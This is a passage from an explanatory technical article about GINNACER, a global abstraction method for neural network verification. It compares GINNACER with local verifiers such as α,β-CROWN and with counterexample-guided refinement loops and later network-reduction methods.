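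All of these results use maximum compression, where GINNACER accepts every merge that passes its test. In an appendix, Manino and colleagues left the first layer or first few layers unchanged and abstracted the rest. The margins shrank as they left more layers unchanged, with a few exceptions that they attribute to drawing a separate random sample for each measurement. A user can therefore get tighter bounds by keeping more ReLUs. But the experiment varied only the number of early layers left unchanged, so it does not show whether removing the same number of ReLUs elsewhere, or merging only the most similar neurons in each layer, would give tighter bounds.

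### How long it takes

The slowest part of building a GINNACER abstraction is the search for neurons to merge. In the worst case, it tests 1,225 merges for an ACAS Xu layer of 50 neurons, 32,640 for an MNIST layer of 256, and about 10.6 million for a Visual Wake Words layer of 4,608. In the experiments, Elboher and colleagues' greedy method became inefficient on wide layers. Random merging, as in Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's method, was faster than the greedy search.

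GINNACER's abstractions ran slower than the original networks, despite having fewer ReLUs. On MNIST, the abstraction took 0.0207 seconds on average, about four times as long as the original network's 0.00478 seconds. The standard deviations were of the same order of magnitude as the averages, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The other abstractions were also slower than the original networks, and the one by Elboher and colleagues was the slowest because it can create four copies of each neuron.

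This slowdown is unsurprising, because most of the running time goes into multiplying by the weights, and GINNACER does more of this multiplication than the original network. Any benefit from fewer ReLUs would have to come during verification, but the paper contains no verification experiment.

### Local verifiers since then

Local methods have advanced considerably since FastLin. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by Huan Zhang, one of FastLin's two joint first authors. By 2024 the team had won VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, four times in a row (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). α,β-CROWN came first again in 2025, ahead of six other tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

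It also came first among the 13 tools in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which Manino co-authored, describes a competition with 3,618 verification problems. The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, but the largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Vibecheck, a verifier its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

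α,β-CROWN still replaces each ReLU that may switch with linear bounds, but it improves on FastLin in two main ways. FastLin gives its lower line the same slope as its upper line, although any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 would also be sound. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. If the bound is still too loose to prove the property, the verifier divides the problem into smaller ones, a technique called branch and bound. It can, for instance, treat a neuron as active in one case and inactive in the other, which makes that neuron exact in both. In the earlier example with ε = 1, splitting on the first neuron would reduce FastLin's margin from 2.375 to at most 0.875 in each case.

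The competition also included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the property using CROWN with adjustable slopes, but never splits the problem. It came ninth, running on a machine without a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN also directly handles convolutional layers, transformers and activation functions other than ReLU. GINNACER roughly matches FastLin, a 2018 method that has neither adjustable slopes nor branch and bound.

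## Use in verification, and reception

A property proved for an abstraction also holds for the original network, but a counterexample found in the abstraction may be spurious. Verifiers often handle spurious counterexamples with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which starts from a coarse abstraction and refines it each time one appears.

### The refinement loop

Elboher and colleagues use the following version:

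1. Merge neurons to produce a small abstract network.
2. Run a verifier on the abstract network. If the property holds there, it also holds for the original, and the procedure stops.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run the original network on the same input. If the original also violates the property there, the property is false and the procedure stops.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Split a merged neuron and return to step 2.

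Suppose the verifier checks that the two-neuron network's output never exceeds 800 for x between 20 and 21, and it returns x = 20 as a counterexample for the merged network. The original network outputs 680 at x = 20, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the merged neuron restores the original network, and the verifier proves the property in the second round.

A larger network offers many possible splits, so Elboher and colleagues score each original neuron by how much it differs from the merged neuron. They multiply the difference in an incoming weight by the difference in value at the spurious counterexample. In one of their examples, three neurons have weights of 1, 4 and 2 on the first input, and the merged neuron has a weight of 4. At the counterexample (1, 0), the three neurons' values are also 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron's value is 4. The scores are 3 × 3 = 9, 0 × 0 =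 0 and 2 × 2 = 4, so the method splits off the first neuron. The score ignores outgoing weights, so it doesn't always pick the neuron that contributes most to the error in the output. One split may not remove the counterexample, but the loop always ends if the verifier does, because enough splits restore the original network.

Elboher and colleagues tested the loop with the verifier Marabou on 90 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 20 hours each. Marabou solved 35 queries alone and 58 with the loop. On the queries that both versions solved, the median solving time fell from 63,671 seconds (almost 18 hours) to 1,045 seconds. The final abstract networks averaged 385 nodes, more than the original 310, because the method splits neurons before merging them. They were still easier to verify, presumably because many of the original neurons remained merged.

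Results were mixed on 900 robustness queries, which tested whether changing each input by up to 0.1 could make the second-best advisory overtake the best one. On the queries that both versions solved, the loop cut the median time from 15.07 to 0.026 seconds, but it solved only 805 queries, compared with 893 for Marabou alone. The loop is very fast when a coarse network is enough, but it can lose time on repeated rounds when it isn't. Cohen and colleagues also found that abstraction-refinement methods often produce networks that are too abstract.

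Other researchers improved the abstraction-refinement loop before GINNACER appeared. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) introduced different abstraction and refinement steps and reported that its method ran 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the most relevant earlier one. GINNACER's experiments did not include the 2022 method.

### What GINNACER would add to the loop

Manino and colleagues believe that loops built on global abstractions need better abstractions to become mainstream, and they offer GINNACER as a contribution towards that. They did not test it in a loop or use it to verify any property, so its performance in a loop is unknown, although some of its behaviour follows from its construction.

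The clearest advantage is in the first round. The centroid can never be a spurious counterexample, because the bounds are exact at that point. In the two-neuron network, with x = 20 as the centroid, a verifier can prove the property without refinement.

Refinement is less straightforward. Splitting a group of neurons that share a ReLU tightens the bounds, but even splitting every group does not restore the original network, because GINNACER's lower bound always drops the correction. For example, the three-neuron layer from earlier, with centroid (1, 1), could feed an output equal to minus the third neuron's output. At (0, 1) the true output is −1, but GINNACER's upper bound is 0. A verifier trying to prove that the output stays below −0.5 near this point would find a spurious counterexample, and it could not split a group to remove it because the third neuron already has its own ReLU. The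 refinement loop would have to restore whole layers of the original network.

It could also build a second abstraction with the spurious counterexample as its centroid. Both upper bounds hold everywhere, so the smaller of the two is also a valid upper bound, and it equals the true output at the counterexample. This always removes the counterexample in one step, which Elboher and colleagues' splits cannot guarantee. The loop would also have to end, because the centroid affects an abstraction only by determining which neurons are active there and which share a ReLU. There are finitely many such combinations, and each round must add a new one. But each abstraction adds its own ReLUs. If each kept half of the original number, three of them together would have more ReLUs than the original network.

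For networks with few inputs, checking a single GINNACER abstraction may not require a solver. If GINNACER abstracts every layer, its convex upper bound reaches its maximum at a corner of the input box, and the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network give 32 corners. Manino and colleagues measured about 0.0008 seconds per evaluation on one of these networks, so checking every corner would take about 0.025 seconds. This works equally well if no neurons share a ReLU, and the bounds are then at least as tight, so reducing the number of ReLUs doesn't help here. The 784 inputs of an MNIST image give far too many corners to check.

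Tighter bounds may not lead directly to faster verification, because wherever all of GINNACER's shared ReLUs are inactive, the original network is affine and should already be easy to verify. GINNACER can therefore help only in larger regions, where its bounds are no longer exact but may still be tight enough.

Second, a more precise starting point did not help Elboher and colleagues. They tried stopping the initial merging as soon as the property failed at any of a set of sample inputs, a check similar to GINNACER's test at the centroid. Merging as much as possible was almost always faster, perhaps because Marabou solved the coarse queries so quickly that the extra rounds took little time. Their 900 robustness queries would be a good test for GINNACER, since each has a natural centroid and only five inputs. The loop left 95 of them unsolved, and tighter bounds might reduce that number.

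### Other proposed uses

Manino and colleagues suggest two uses outside verification loops. The first is in control systems, where a neural network controls a machine and its outputs affect the inputs it receives next. Researchers use abstractions to study whether such a system is stable and which states it can reach, but Manino and colleagues consider the existing ones too conservative and valid only locally. GINNACER's bounds would remain valid wherever the system went, but would widen as it moved away from the centroid.

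The second is to explain why compression affects robustness. Experiments have found that distillation, pruning and quantisation can all make a network less vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input, but no solid theory explains why. Manino and colleagues think compression methods with guaranteed error bounds could help to build one, but they do not outline it. GINNACER's own form of compression is also rather different, since it keeps every neuron's linear term and returns intervals.

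### The authors' later work

In his 2023 talk, Manino described GINNACER as better than existing global abstractions and competitive with local ones, then asked, "Is it enough?" He said simple rules such as pruning and merging were limited, and argued that abstraction methods need to reason about several layers at once, whereas GINNACER chooses its groups one layer at a time. He also pointed to a "subtle trade-off between abstraction and solving". Making a network smaller can speed up each query but also produce more spurious counterexamples, as Elboher and colleagues' mixed results suggest.

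The same talk covered CEG4N, a project in which all three of GINNACER's authors took part. CEG4N applies a counterexample loop to quantisation. A search algorithm looks for the smallest number of bits that preserves the network's behaviour on a set of test inputs, and a verifier checks whether the quantised network is equivalent to the original. If it isn't, the counterexample joins the test set and the search starts again. Manino reported that verification was slow but that the loop needed only a few rounds. GINNACER lacks this full loop and compresses networks in a different way.

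Manino and Cordeiro later co-wrote a broader paper on the field, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), which divides the properties people want to verify into three kinds. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, concern inputs near a given data point. Hyper-properties require guarantees for any input. One example is global robustness, which means that a small change to any input has only a small effect on the output. Domain-specific properties come from the meaning of the data. For instance, one ACAS Xu property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

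Although its abstractions are global, GINNACER is poorly suited to verifying hyper-properties. Comparing its bounds at two nearby inputs cannot show that the outputs differ by less than roughly the margin there. Unless that margin stays at zero, it grows without limit along a line away from the centroid, so it eventually exceeds any tolerance. Proving global robustness even over a bounded range could require many centroids. Domain-specific properties may be a better fit because they can cover fairly large regions without covering the whole input space.

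Demand for bounds that hold everywhere may also be limited. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the inputs a network can encounter in normal operation. People usually approximate these inputs with small regions around the training examples, which are the kind of regions local bounds are designed for. The standard query language for verifiers also cannot express hyper-properties without special tooling.

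Cordeiro and colleagues do not cite GINNACER, although they cite CEG4N and the group's benchmark of neural networks written in C. Their paper is not a survey, so the omission is only weak evidence of how they regard the method. The C benchmark reflects another of their concerns, that a proof about a network that uses real numbers may not hold for the program that runs it, because computers round their results. GINNACER's soundness proof also assumes exact real arithmetic.

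### Reception and later reduction methods

GINNACER seems to have had little influence. Researchers outside the original group do not appear to have built on it, though some may have cited it in passing. Work on reducing networks for verification has continued, but mostly with other constructions.

*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) replaces a neuron with a linear combination of other neurons. In the two-neuron network, the second neuron's output is always a tenth of the first's, so we can delete the second neuron and raise the first one's outgoing weight from 3 to 3 + 4 × 0.1 = 3.4 without changing the output for any x. GINNACER's bounds for the same network are loose when x is negative. This example is unusually easy because neurons in a trained network are rarely exact multiples of one another.

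*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* presents a method that shrinks a network by replacing some of its neurons. The replacement generally introduces an error, which the method estimates over a set of inputs using the network's weights. If the original and reduced networks label an input differently, the method treats that input as a counterexample and can restore a deleted neuron. The paper reports better reductions than earlier methods that replaced neurons less flexibly. Like GINNACER, the method aims for a smaller network with a known error, but it uses neither a centroid nor shared corrections.

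*An Abstraction Neural Network Generator for Efficient Formal Verification*, also from 2023, stays closer to the older merging approach. It uses a distance measure to merge neurons and reports more precise outputs than other leading methods. A similar measure might also improve GINNACER's choice of groups.

More recent work builds an abstraction for one query. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the abstraction from CORA, an existing verification tool, rather than GINNACER's. CORA's abstract networks can have intervals as biases to account for removed neurons. In the two-neuron network, the second neuron's output is between 20 and 21 when x is between 20 and 21. Replacing that neuron with this interval adds 4 × [20, 21] = [80, 84] to the output, so the upper bound is 30x + 84. Its maximum is 714, the same as the true maximum, and the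 network has only one ReLU left. But the bound holds only for x in that range, so a different query needs a new abstraction.

The paper's main contribution is to combine this abstraction with proofs that a separate program can check. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but without such a proof, accepting that no counterexample exists means trusting a complicated verifier. Marabou can already produce such proofs, and the 2025 method extends them to cover the step from the original network to the abstract one. The same should be possible for GINNACER, since a checker given its groups and linear terms would mainly have to confirm that each shared weight and bias is at least as large as those it replaces.

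*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses abstraction to find a set of input features that guarantees a network's prediction even if the other features change by a limited amount. Like GINNACER, it builds each abstract network around one input, but its abstract networks are valid only within a chosen distance of that input. If an abstract network is too coarse, the method can refine it into a larger one with strictly tighter output sets, while GINNACER has no comparable procedure.
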